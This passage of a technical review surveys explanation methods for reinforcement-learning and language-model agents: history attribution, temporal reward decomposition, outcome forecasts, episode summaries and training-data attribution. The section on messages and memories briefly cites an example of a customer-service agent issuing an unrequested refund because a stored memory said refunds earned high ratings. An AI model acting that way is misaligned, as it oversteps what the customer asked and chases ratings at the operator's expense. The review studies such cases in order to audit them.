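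$$\hat{\rho}_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

They checked the range measure on a task where the agent must repeat the observation from exactly k steps ago. For k = 1, one recurrent agent earned 98 per cent of the maximum return and did best with only the last two observations. Its measured range was 8.4 steps, although the task requires looking back only one. Part of this error comes from the formula, which averages influence over all later outputs but always counts the distance to the end of the window. An agent that perfectly copied the previous observation would score about 11 in a 50-step window.

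Truncating the history is more informative. For k = 10, a larger network scored 0.98 when it rebuilt its memory from the last 18 observations, but 0.05 with only the last nine, which don't include the one it needs. Oddly, it scored only 0.56 with its full history, so the truncated agent's behaviour is not a reliable guide to the normal agent's.

### Messages, memories and tool outputs

When the agent is a language model, its history is text, such as user requests, retrieved memories, its own reasoning and tool outputs. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund when the customer has only asked about a late delivery. No error appears in the log. The cause is a stored memory that refunds earned high ratings.

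Their method reveals the history to the model one component at a time. After each component, it computes the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took, and the component's score is the rise:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

Within the high-scoring components, it then scores single sentences by combining a deletion test and a keep-only test, both measured by the action's log-probability.

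Qian and colleagues tested this method on eight histories they had constructed and run with the model Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. That explanation is plausible, but eight constructed cases can only show that the method finds causes its designers expected.

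A more basic difficulty is that the fixed order can hide the cue in the junction example. The cue comes first and adds nothing, and then the junction gets all the credit. The method therefore misses the cue, as a map of the present frame would, even though it covers the entire history. It could likewise miss a memory that matters only in combination with a later tool result, and the sentence tests wouldn't recover it, because they are applied only to components that already scored highly. Leave-one-out would catch the cue, but agents often restate tool outputs in later messages, and then deleting the original may change very little.

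*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches on more than 1,300 labelled histories, including completed tasks, unsafe actions and refusals. Each label names one primary cause, and some also list a chain of contributing steps. Both methods' results differed substantially between settings, for example between nearby and distant causes. A language model produced the labels and humans reviewed them. The labels therefore record what readers of the log judged to be the cause, so agreement with them measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

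It may also be wrong to look for a single primary cause. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that the text behind an agent's choice of tool can differ from the source of an identifier it passes to that tool. In the refund case, the memory could explain the refund, while an earlier database lookup explains the order number. The paper therefore has the auditor first state the question in words. It also notes that repeated alteration takes more computation as the history gets longer and more actions are reviewed. Leave-one-out would take 10,000 altered runs to check 100 actions with an average of 100 earlier components each.

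### Robots that combine cameras and instructions

A *vision-language-action* policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its attention often follows the task. *VLA-Trace* (2026) examined two-part tasks, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it, and found that attention moved from the stove to the pot. This is consistent with the policy tracking its progress, but doesn't by itself show that attention to the pot caused the movement.

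Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, tied attention more closely to the actions of robots that follow route instructions. They multiplied each attention weight between a word and an image patch by the derivative of the chosen action's score with respect to that weight. A patch therefore scores highly only if it receives attention and has some local influence on the action. They then adjusted the current view's map of patch scores using past views, favouring those associated with the same part of the instruction.

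An older method's maps were 96.8 per cent similar between stages of a route, and the new method reduced this to 57.4 per cent. A policy might really be responding to the same things throughout, so lower similarity is not necessarily better. The masking test is stronger evidence. It measured how far the action's log-probability fell when the highlighted regions were masked, then subtracted the average fall from random masks to remove some of the effect of masking itself. On one set of routes, the new method scored 0.32, against 0.18 for the best older method. On another set, the two were almost level, at 0.285 and 0.278.

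Adding past views to a basic version raised the masking score only from 0.266 to 0.278, whereas a filter that removed isolated spots from the map raised it to 0.308. The maps suggested reasons for three failures. In one, the robot turned left too early while its attribution had shifted to a later clause of the instruction. Nobody altered that clause to check whether the robot would then have gone the correct way.

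Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, instead reran the robot with inputs missing and recorded whether it still completed the task. They divided a successful run into phases wherever the robot's movements changed markedly, and treated each type of input in each phase as one player in the Shapley calculation. The four types were an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's sense of its own position, and the instruction. Grouping steps into phases limits how thinly credit is spread across near-identical frames. Rerunning the robot also ensures that its later observations follow from what it actually did, although the values substituted for missing inputs are still artificial.

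Half of the 30 simulated tasks had five phases, which makes 20 players and more than a million subsets. Kim and Park sampled 128 orders of arrival, which takes 2,688 simulated runs per task. That many runs is practical in a simulator but hardly on a real robot.

The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. To test the rankings, the researchers removed the top-ranked inputs and measured the loss of success, on a scale where random rankings scored 0.28. Their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for ranking inputs by their immediate effect on the action. Leave-one-out scored 0.78, which is not clearly worse than their method. It did much worse than their method when the robot had to work with only the top-ranked inputs, although no method scored well on that test.

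Replacing inputs with grey, blurred or noisy versions instead of averages changed the rankings somewhat (correlations were between 0.73 and 0.82), but the top three inputs mostly stayed the same. The order of the leading inputs is therefore more dependable than the exact scores.

The reruns also show when inputs depend on each other. For an early input i and a later input j, Kim and Park compute

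$$I_{ij} = V(\text{both}) - V(i) - V(j) + V(\text{neither})$$

where V is the success rate, and average this over different sets of other inputs. In the junction example, with the probability of the correct turn as V, the result is 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the cue and the junction complement each other. A negative value suggests that one input can partly replace the other. In fresh runs, the strongest complementary pairs averaged +0.18 and the pairs that had looked redundant averaged −0.07, so the robot's inputs supported each other more clearly than they duplicated each other. All of this comes from one policy in simulation, and the phases for each task come from a single successful run.

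## Forecasting the outcomes an agent expects

An agent often acts for a reward that arrives many steps later. Explanations that attribute an action to past inputs leave out this reward, even though many agents estimate their future reward every time they choose an action. This estimate, called the action-value, is a single number, so it does not show which rewards the agent expects or when.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies down, it collects a 1-point coin on each of its second to fifth steps. If it flies up, it collects nothing until it reaches a 4-point treasure chest on the fifth step. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down is worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52, and flying up is worth 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26. Both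 routes yield 4 points in total, and the drone flies down only because discounting favours early rewards. A reader couldn't work this out from the two values alone, because 3.26 could equally come from a reward of 3.26 on the next step, or from an even chance of 6.52.

### Earlier ways to divide a value

Of the 31 works that Saulières lists as justifying an action by its expected consequences, 16 forecast states and 10 forecast rewards, often through *reward decomposition*. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed this method in 2019. The designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful components c, and the agent learns a separate value for each:

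$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

For the drone, flying up would then be worth 3.26 from chests and 0 from coins. These values show which reward the drone expects, but not when it expects to get it. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) also describes a version that draws the separate values as heat maps over the environment.

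The method is still in use. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) divides the value of a footballer's action into three weighted expected quantities, which concern shots, the end of possession and time with the ball in the attacking third. An analyst can change the weights and get new values immediately, but the forecasts still describe play under the old weights, so the paper treats such changes as a sensitivity analysis.

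Yau and colleagues (2020) instead trained a map, alongside the value function, of how often the agent can expect to be in each state and take each action. They called this the agent's intended outcomes. The map discounts later visits, so a low number can mean either an unlikely visit or a late one.

Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) simulated the most likely path after an action and compared it with the path of a policy closer to what the user expected. Their method shows the order of events, but it requires a simulator and ignores all less likely paths. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses their method to split values over time without retraining the agent, and uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns separate components.

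Researchers can also study an undivided value by altering the observation and recording how the value changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this for an agent trained for 10 billion steps in the survival game Crafter. The effect of a visible diamond on the value depended on whether the agent had an iron pickaxe, which it needs to collect diamonds. So the value function reflects this rule of the game, but the test doesn't show when the agent expects to get the diamond.

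### One forecast per step

Towers and colleagues' method, *Temporal Reward Decomposition*, makes the network output a list of expected rewards instead of their total. For each action, the list has N entries for the next N steps and a final entry for everything later:

$$\mathbf{q}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

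Each average is for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy. Without the final entry, which is zero, the drone's list is (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for flying down and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for flying up.

The entries add up to the ordinary action-value, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on each other. The agent can therefore still add up each action's list and choose the action with the largest total. The list can't be recovered from the total, since many lists have the same total.

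A reward that lies i steps ahead now will lie i − 1 steps ahead after the next step, and the training method makes use of this. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where a′ is the action with the largest total. The targets for its old list are then

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a') \ \text{ for } 1 \le i < N, \qquad y_N = \gamma\,\big[q_{N-1}(s',a') + q_N(s',a')\big]$$

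The loss is the average squared difference between each entry and its target. For example, after the drone's first move down, its new list begins (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86). If we multiply these numbers by 0.95, shift them one place to the right and put the actual reward of 0 in front, we get the original list.

Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the entries, as in ordinary Q-learning. The entries did not converge to the right rewards, which is unsurprising because that loss doesn't penalise putting a reward in the wrong entry.

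Looking further ahead with one entry per step takes more outputs, so the method can also let each entry cover w steps. With w = 2 and N = 2, the drone's lists become (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) and (0, 0, 3.26). Six entries that cover five steps each reach as far ahead as 30 single-step entries, but they don't show which of the five steps a reward falls on.

### Retraining agents that play Atari

An existing agent's network produces only totals, so it needs retraining to produce lists. Towers and colleagues started from published agents for three Atari games. They trained each new agent first on a published agent's recorded experience, with an extra loss that encouraged it to choose similar actions, and then on its own play.

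| Game | Original agent's score | Retrained agent's score (N = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 387 | 399 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game, and the retrained agents had extra practice, so the gains don't show that forecasting improves play. But forecasting evidently does little harm. Across three repeats, changing N from 5 to 25 or w from 1 to 5 made little difference to the final scores, and training ran about 10 per cent slower.

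The retrained agents' totals were also close to the originals', especially with single-step entries, but agents with similar totals can still act differently. A retrained agent's forecasts are about its own choices, so they apply to the original only as far as the two agents act alike.

The researchers then trained agents to forecast 40 steps ahead. Training clips the rewards in these games to 0 or 1, so once the discount is removed, each entry in the forecast is also the probability of a reward at that step. In one Space Invaders position, the agent forecast a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. The peaks at 6 and 15 steps were sharp, but the forecast for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40, apparently because the agent expected the reward but couldn't predict exactly when it would come.

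Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, adds that in videos of whole episodes the peaks in the forecasts move towards the present "like waves", and takes this to show that the agent clearly understands its future rewards. This movement is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because the loss trains successive forecasts to agree in this way. A better test would compare each peak with the rewards the agent later collected.

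Separate entries also allow a separate saliency map for each future reward. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, which measures how strongly the features in one layer of a network affect a chosen output. In a Breakout image, the map for the next step's reward centred on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This makes sense because the remaining bricks matter for longer than the ball's current position. Atrey and colleagues' experiments on the same game are a reason to test this interpretation, for example by moving the bricks in the game and checking whether distant forecasts change more than near ones.

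Subtracting one action's list from another's gives a contrastive explanation. When the researchers compared firing with doing nothing in the submarine game Seaquest, the difference had one spike in favour of firing, another soon afterwards in favour of waiting, and then almost nothing. Firing brings the reward slightly sooner, and an agent that waits will probably fire a moment later. Comparing the two actions' ordinary action-values would show only a small gap. For people who can't read such plots, Towers had a language model put the forecasts into words and tested the summaries on 100 people.

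### Forecasting events and untaken actions

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast anything that a user can express as a number o at each step. Their *expected future outcome* is the average of that number h steps ahead, after starting with action a in state s and then following policy π:

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\big]$$

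If o is the reward, these forecasts split the action-value by time step, as the drone's list does. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the forecast is the probability of that event at step h. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people find such probabilities particularly easy to interpret. If exactly one of a set of events happens at each step, and each event has a fixed reward, then multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward at that step.

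These forecasts can be learned by recording what happens h steps after each action, but only for actions the agent takes. A contrastive explanation also needs a forecast for the alternative action. Making the agent try other actions doesn't fully solve this problem, because the agent may experiment again during the steps that follow. The recorded outcome may then differ from what would have happened if the agent had returned to its normal policy.

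*Fixed-horizon temporal difference learning*, which De Asis and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets around this. It learns Q_h, the expected discounted total of o over the next h steps, from the total for a horizon one step shorter. The target is

$$o_t + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi, \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

Recorded experience supplies only the immediate result of the first action, which can be any action at all. The next action a′ comes from the policy under study, whatever the agent did at that point in the recording. The forecast therefore covers an unusual first move followed by normal behaviour. The outcome at a single step is the difference between two neighbouring totals:

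$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

Suppose the empty corridor robot wastes its first move by going right. Its expected number of deliveries, without discounting, is then 0 over seven steps and 1 over eight, so the delivery falls on the eighth step. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct totals if they are stored in a table, the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof works from the shortest horizon to the longest, because each total depends only on the total for the horizon one step shorter.

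They also argue that exploratory data can't train the single-step outcomes directly, so they learn totals and subtract. This claim seems too strong, because the shifting targets in Towers and colleagues' loss do train single-step rewards directly from such data. Subtraction also magnifies any error in the totals, because the difference is divided by γʰ. With a discount factor of 0.95, errors grow almost fivefold at 30 steps, though training the forecasts without discounting would avoid this.

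More importantly, the list in Temporal Reward Decomposition is the agent's own estimate, and its total decides the action. If the drone expects a chest that isn't there, the chest appears in the list. Temporal Policy Decomposition trains a separate forecaster on what actually happens, so its forecast would leave the chest out. An engineer who wants to know why the drone flew up needs the mistaken forecast, while an operator deciding whether to let it fly needs the accurate one. Neither forecast establishes that the network contains a plan, which would require evidence from its internal activity.

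### A taxi that may need fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi uses one unit of fuel and loses 1 point each time it tries to move. One attempt in ten fails because of traffic, and the taxi stays where it is but still uses the fuel. The taxi earns 10 points for the pick-up and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel.

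They compared two situations that differed only in the fuel level.

| Most likely timing | 10 units of fuel | 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Usually none | Steps 4–12 |
| Pick-up | Steps 4–5 | From step 18 |
| Drop-off | Steps 9–10 | Steps 23–29 |

With 10 units of fuel the taxi usually drives directly, and with 9 it refuels first. A reader can see this threshold in the forecasts without reading the policy. The forecasts also give a small probability of refuelling with 10 units, because the taxi diverts to the petrol station if it meets traffic early on.

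Explaining why the threshold lies there takes a further calculation. The timings suggest that the direct trip needs eight successful moves. If so, a taxi that drove on regardless of traffic would run out of fuel about 7 per cent of the time with 10 units, but about 23 per cent with 9. Because running out incurs a penalty of 100 points, the added risk makes the detour much more attractive. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who finds the remaining risk too high could increase the penalty, so that the taxi refuels even with 10 units.

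In another situation, the policy chose to go south. The forecast for this action showed a quick pick-up and drop-off, but also a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The forecast for going east showed a comparable risk of running out, along with a longer trip and a stop for fuel. By step 29, the expected return was clearly higher for going south. An operator who saw only the forecast for south might well have been misled into overriding the taxi.

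### Rare but large errors

The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check their forecasts against them. They did this for the states that came up in 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten training runs. Three of the six events show the pattern:

| Event | Mean squared error, chosen actions | Mean squared error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
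|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.00019 | 0.00011 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.000004 | 0.000007 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Moving | 0.00049 | 0.00059 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude from the tiny mean squared errors that the explanations are reliable, but the largest error for an unchosen action is 0.78, so an event forecast at 10 per cent could have a true probability of 88 per cent. The average can be low despite such errors because most events are very unlikely at most steps, which makes a forecast near zero usually almost exactly right. If 999 forecasts in 1,000 were perfect and the last was wrong by 0.7, the mean squared error would be only 0.00049.

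The worst errors are in forecasts for actions the agent would not take, and contrastive explanations depend on those forecasts. All the estimates start at zero, so incomplete training mostly leaves probabilities too low. Ruggeri and colleagues assign the leftover probability to the episode having ended, but label it "terminated/unknown" because some of it belongs to events that the forecasts underestimate. A user would need to know which forecasts are poorly trained, and the researchers propose adding confidence intervals in future work.

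### What lies beyond the horizon

A forecast must stop at some finite horizon H. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, rewards beyond H contribute at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the value, and the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). Rewards beyond the horizon can therefore contribute at most a fraction γᴴ of the maximum.

At 30 steps, this share is 21 per cent for a discount factor of 0.95 and 74 per cent for 0.99. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes 59 steps at 0.95 and 299 at 0.99. The Atari agents with 40-step forecasts used a discount factor of 0.99, so up to 67 per cent of the maximum could lie outside the steps they forecast separately. Temporal Reward Decomposition includes this amount in its final entry, but does not show its timing.

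These figures are upper limits, and the real share depends on the task. The drone collects everything within five steps, but a five-step forecast for the corridor robot would omit the delivery, which happens on the sixth. A user who saw five zeros for each action might conclude that the robot had no reason to go left.

### Averages over different futures

Expected outcomes also average over futures that can't both happen. An expected reward of 5 can mean a certain 5 or an even chance of 0 and 10. Forecasting events instead of rewards separates these two cases, but it doesn't show which events occur together. Suppose a taxi has a 50 per cent chance of refuelling at step 4 and a 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel at step 10. It might always run out if it skips the petrol station and never if it refuels, or refuelling might make no difference. The operator would want to know which is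 true, but the two probabilities are the same either way.

Ruggeri and colleagues left forecasts of full distributions to later research. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) present SPOT, a method that shows separate possible futures as paths through a tree. SPOT samples 100 actions from the policy in the current state, merges identical ones into branches and runs a simulator to get the state at the end of each branch. It then does the same from each new state. Because each path is one possible future, refuelling and running out of fuel would appear on the same path only if both could happen in the same future.

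The tree still covers only part of what might happen. SPOT simulates each action once per state, so it samples only one of the action's possible outcomes, however many times the policy picks it. If an agent has action-values instead of probabilities, SPOT converts them with a standard formula, the softmax. The drone's action-values of 3.52 and 3.26 would become probabilities of about 56 and 44 per cent, although an agent that always takes the action with the larger value would never fly up.

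Gozlan and Goldman tried SPOT on simulated traffic lights. They placed a stationary car upstream of the road sensors, so that a queue built up where the agent couldn't detect it. Shortly afterwards, SPOT advised the operator to override the agent's choice, although the agent's observation looked normal. However, the simulator contained the stationary car, and in a real city it would include the obstruction only if somebody had already reported it. The trees also covered only three decisions, or about 15 seconds, and one example can't show whether following the advice would reduce delays in general.

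Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, forecast the spread of the return along with its average. For the certain 5 and the even chance of 0 and 10, the averages are equal but the variances are 0 and 25. Their network learns from game boards with random squares hidden, which allows it to divide the variance of the return G into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(Q(O,a) \mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid O,a) \mid o_C\big]$$

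Here o_C is the visible portion of the board and O is the whole board. The first part is uncertainty that seeing more squares would remove. The second part remains even when every square is visible, for example because the opponent moves at random. Shapley values then show how much each square reduces either part.

In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, the network's scores for the squares had rank correlations with the exact scores of 0.64 for the removable part and 0.69 for the rest, better than two other methods. Against a stronger opponent, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.85. Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that correct ranking doesn't establish that the predicted variances are right. Their method also omits the agent's uncertainty from insufficient training, and it forecasts the spread of the total return but not when the risk occurs.

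### Forecasts built into a robot's policy

In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) train a far larger policy to make forecasts. The policy is a robot model with about 6 billion parameters, trained on more than 20,000 hours of recorded robot movement. Before each movement, it estimates the task's progress, the movements leading up to the next event (such as gripping an object) and the variance of its own commands. In a smaller trial on five simulated tasks, a policy without the forecasts succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time. Adding them late in training raised this to 72.8 per cent, and including them from the start raised it to 79.6 per cent.

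On seven real tasks, the full model's progress estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with actual progress. Elapsed time would also correlate highly with progress in a successful run, but in one sorting task the estimate fell when the robot abandoned an object without gripping it. Changes in the variance warned of failures an average of 1.54 seconds ahead, with false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs.

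Lou and colleagues describe these forecasts as part of the robot's control, not as a description added afterwards. This is only partly true of the event forecast, which they disconnected from the action network in four of the seven real tasks because the robot did better without it. The progress estimate comes from recordings of many operators and policies, including over 1,000 hours of failures. It therefore reflects how similar situations turned out in those recordings, and this robot's outcomes may differ. Lou and colleagues note that finding the cause of an error would take intervention experiments.

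The multi-step decision trees of Hirota and colleagues can also be used to predict a bad outcome. Each output contains ten actions, but the agent carries out only the first and shows the rest to the user. Training rewards the tree when its outputs at earlier steps correctly predicted the agent's current action. To forecast a crash, the researchers fed the ten actions into a model of a simulated lunar lander in strong wind and checked where it ended up.

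In 96 test runs, the forecasts predicted 15 of the 17 crashes, about seven steps in advance. They also predicted a crash in 29 of the 79 runs that ended safely, so only 65 forecasts (68 per cent) were right. Predicting a safe landing every time would have been right in 82 per cent of runs, but it would have missed every crash. About two in three of the warnings were false, so whether they are worth having depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

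## Summaries and queries built from recorded episodes

Unlike a forecast, a recorded episode shows what the agent actually did. Researchers can record thousands of episodes in a simulator, which is too many to watch, so they have looked for ways to pick out the important moments, condense many episodes into one diagram, or search for a particular pattern. Some of these methods need only the recordings, while others also need the agent's action-values or action probabilities.

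### Picking the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their approach to the videos of a player's highlights that sports scouting agencies prepare. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short video of an agent from the moments when its choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state s by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action-values there:

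$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For a car, the gap is small at a junction where the next turning is just as good, and large at a motorway exit that would take half an hour to get back to. The algorithm works while the agent plays:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary isn't full yet, or the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it starts a new clip. A full summary loses its least important clip.
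3. The clip includes some steps before and after the important state, to give the viewer context.
4. The algorithm then skips a fixed number of states, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir summarised the behaviour of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man using clips built around important states. Each summary drew on 50 games and contained five clips. Each clip had 40 states, including ten after the important one. After choosing an important state, the algorithm skipped the next 50 states. The summaries helped people pick the better of two agents, but the selection of clips can also mislead people in several ways.

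Discounting affects which moments seem important. When the loaded corridor robot is in square 4, going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 8.1, a gap of 1.9. When it is empty in square 3, the gap is only 1.1. A wrong move adds two steps in both places, yet HIGHLIGHTS would rank the moment just before the delivery higher.

The skipping rule can leave out the most important moment. For example, importance may rise gradually as a ghost closes in on Pac-Man. The first state that qualifies starts a clip, which ends ten states later. If importance peaks 20 states after the clip starts, the peak falls outside that clip, and the skipping rule prevents it from starting another.

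The formula also depends on the worst available action, which a competent agent would never choose. If a car can always swerve into a wall, nearly every state has a large gap, and the ranking mostly reflects how bad each crash would be. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when an agent has many actions.

A more serious problem is that the action-values are the agent's own estimates. If an agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, it may give every action there a similar value, and HIGHLIGHTS will pass over the situation. Users would probably want to see these situations most.

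Finally, the clips show extremes but not how often they occur, so a viewer who sees five narrow escapes cannot tell how many times the agent was caught. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the selected trajectories as representative of an agent's best performance. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents with very different abilities can get similar summaries, because the same states are often important to both and they may act alike there.

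HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replacing that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important scene can therefore stay if nothing else resembles it. Amir and Amir also suggested scoring whole trajectories instead of single states, and *Know your Trajectory* (2025) derives such a score from the agent's value function. The original HIGHLIGHTS method is still used as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text.

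### Turning episodes into a graph

A graph can summarise many episodes. Each node represents a group of recorded states, and each arrow between nodes is labelled with the share of recorded moves that followed it. Saulières lists nine works that use some kind of graph as a readable stand-in for a policy. One of them, by McCalmon and colleagues in 2022, extracts typical "landmark" states from experience.

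The result depends heavily on which states the researcher merges. Suppose we record the corridor robot's deliveries and sort its states by square alone, ignoring whether it carries the parcel. The robot passes through squares 2 and 3 once in each direction, so the graph has these arrows:

| From square | To the left | To the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
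| 4 | 0% | 100% |

Merging the empty and loaded states removed the information that decides which way the robot goes. If we follow the arrows at random from square 3, two thirds of the walks reach the drop-off point without visiting square 1, where the parcel is, which the real robot never does. We can't see this mistake from the percentages or the average length of a run, because every percentage is correct and the random walks take six steps on average, exactly as many as the real robot.

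Splitting each square into "empty" and "loaded" fixes this graph by leaving it with a single path. In a larger environment, the researcher may not know which distinction matters, and keeping every distinction produces a graph too big to read.

If the robot can't sense its load, the distinction exists only in its memory. A *finite-state machine* can represent this with a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the action and the next internal state for each internal state and observation. The corridor robot needs two internal states, one for before it visits square 1 and one for after. *Know your Trajectory* cites work by Danesh and colleagues (2021) that converts recurrent policies into such machines. The conversion requires access to the network's hidden states as well as a record of the agent's movements. Merging is risky here too, because if two hidden states differ only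 in a fact that the agent will need 100 steps later, a machine that merges them will seem correct until then.

### Finding behaviours that recur

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use an algorithm to find recurring behaviours in recorded trajectories, so researchers don't have to define the groups by hand. A neural network reads a sequence of states and actions, converts each point to the nearest of a fixed set of codes, and learns to predict the following states from those codes. The set had 16 codes for a small grid world and 128 for two harder environments.

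Similar behaviour can still get different codes because of small differences in what came before. The researchers therefore link the codes in a graph and divide it into clusters based on how often one code follows another and how similar the codes are. Using only how often codes follow each other can merge distinct behaviours that usually occur in succession, such as surfacing for oxygen and then diving again, or split one behaviour into several because of minor variations. Using only similarity would ignore the order of events.

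In the submarine game Seaquest, the method found ten clusters. The researchers gave them labels such as "moving left" and "filling oxygen", but three got the same label, "exploration variety". They attributed the repeated label to the use of recordings from partly trained agents, which still explore a lot. They also adjusted the balance between the two criteria until people could easily interpret the clusters, so it isn't surprising that most look meaningful.

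To explain a new action, Rishav and colleagues train a separate imitation policy on each cluster and find the one whose output is closest to the agent's. They report high accuracy but give no figure. The comparison always selects a cluster, even if none fits well, and it tests each imitation policy in states that its cluster may not include. The result shows which recorded behaviour an action resembles, but not that the agent learned the action from those recordings.

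### Tracing a decision to the training data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, ask which past experience led an agent to make a decision. They study *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the environment during training. Their method tests what happens when part of this set is missing:

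1. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers and group similar trajectories.
2. For each group, train a new agent on everything except that group, keeping all other settings the same.
3. In the state under study, find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's.
4. If more than one qualifies, choose the group whose removal changed the dataset least, and attribute the decision to that group.

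In a grid world with 60 trajectories divided into ten groups, removing one group changed the agent's action in 2 to 14 per cent of states. Some decisions depended on trajectories that never came near the agent's current position. A saliency map could not have shown this dependence.

The Seaquest results are much harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight groups changed the action in 90 to 94 per cent of states. If almost any change to the data changes almost every action, we can learn little about the removed group from a changed action. Removing equally large random sets of trajectories would show how much of the effect comes from retraining alone.

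The values also fit poorly with the attributions. Without one group, the agent's estimated return from the start fell from 86 to 3, but only 3 per cent of decisions were attributed to that group. Two other groups together accounted for 57 per cent of the attributions, although removing either one slightly raised the estimated return. The two measures can differ because the method looks for the smallest change in the data that alters a decision, not for the most valuable experience. However, the groups whose removal altered the dataset least received the most decisions, and the rest followed almost in order, so the rule for choosing between candidates seems to determine much of the result.

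Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* and found meaningful groups of trajectories only in the grid world. The original paper's other main claims only partly held up.

Most agents collect their own data as they learn, which makes retraining less practical. An early experience changes the policy, and the new policy determines what the agent experiences next. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by studying one round of training at a time. In each round, the agent records a batch of steps with its current policy and then updates the policy from that batch. The influence of record zᵢ is

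$$I_i = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i) \big\rangle$$

θⱼ is the network's weights at update j, f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an action, and 𝓛 is the training objective. The score is positive if the record moved the weights in a direction that raises f, and negative if it moved them in a direction that lowers f.

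Hu and colleagues used this to follow how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records came from any traffic situation in which slowing down had worked better than expected or another action had worked worse. Later, they came mostly from similar situations, with the car close behind another. Towards the end of training, most influence scores were near zero.

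The records that most reduced the agent's return often had badly wrong estimates of how good an action had been, so a poor action could get credit as a good one. Filtering out harmful records made training faster and raised returns, as predicted, which is good evidence that the scores identify them correctly. But a score covers only one round, so it misses any benefit an experience had by leading the agent to better data later.

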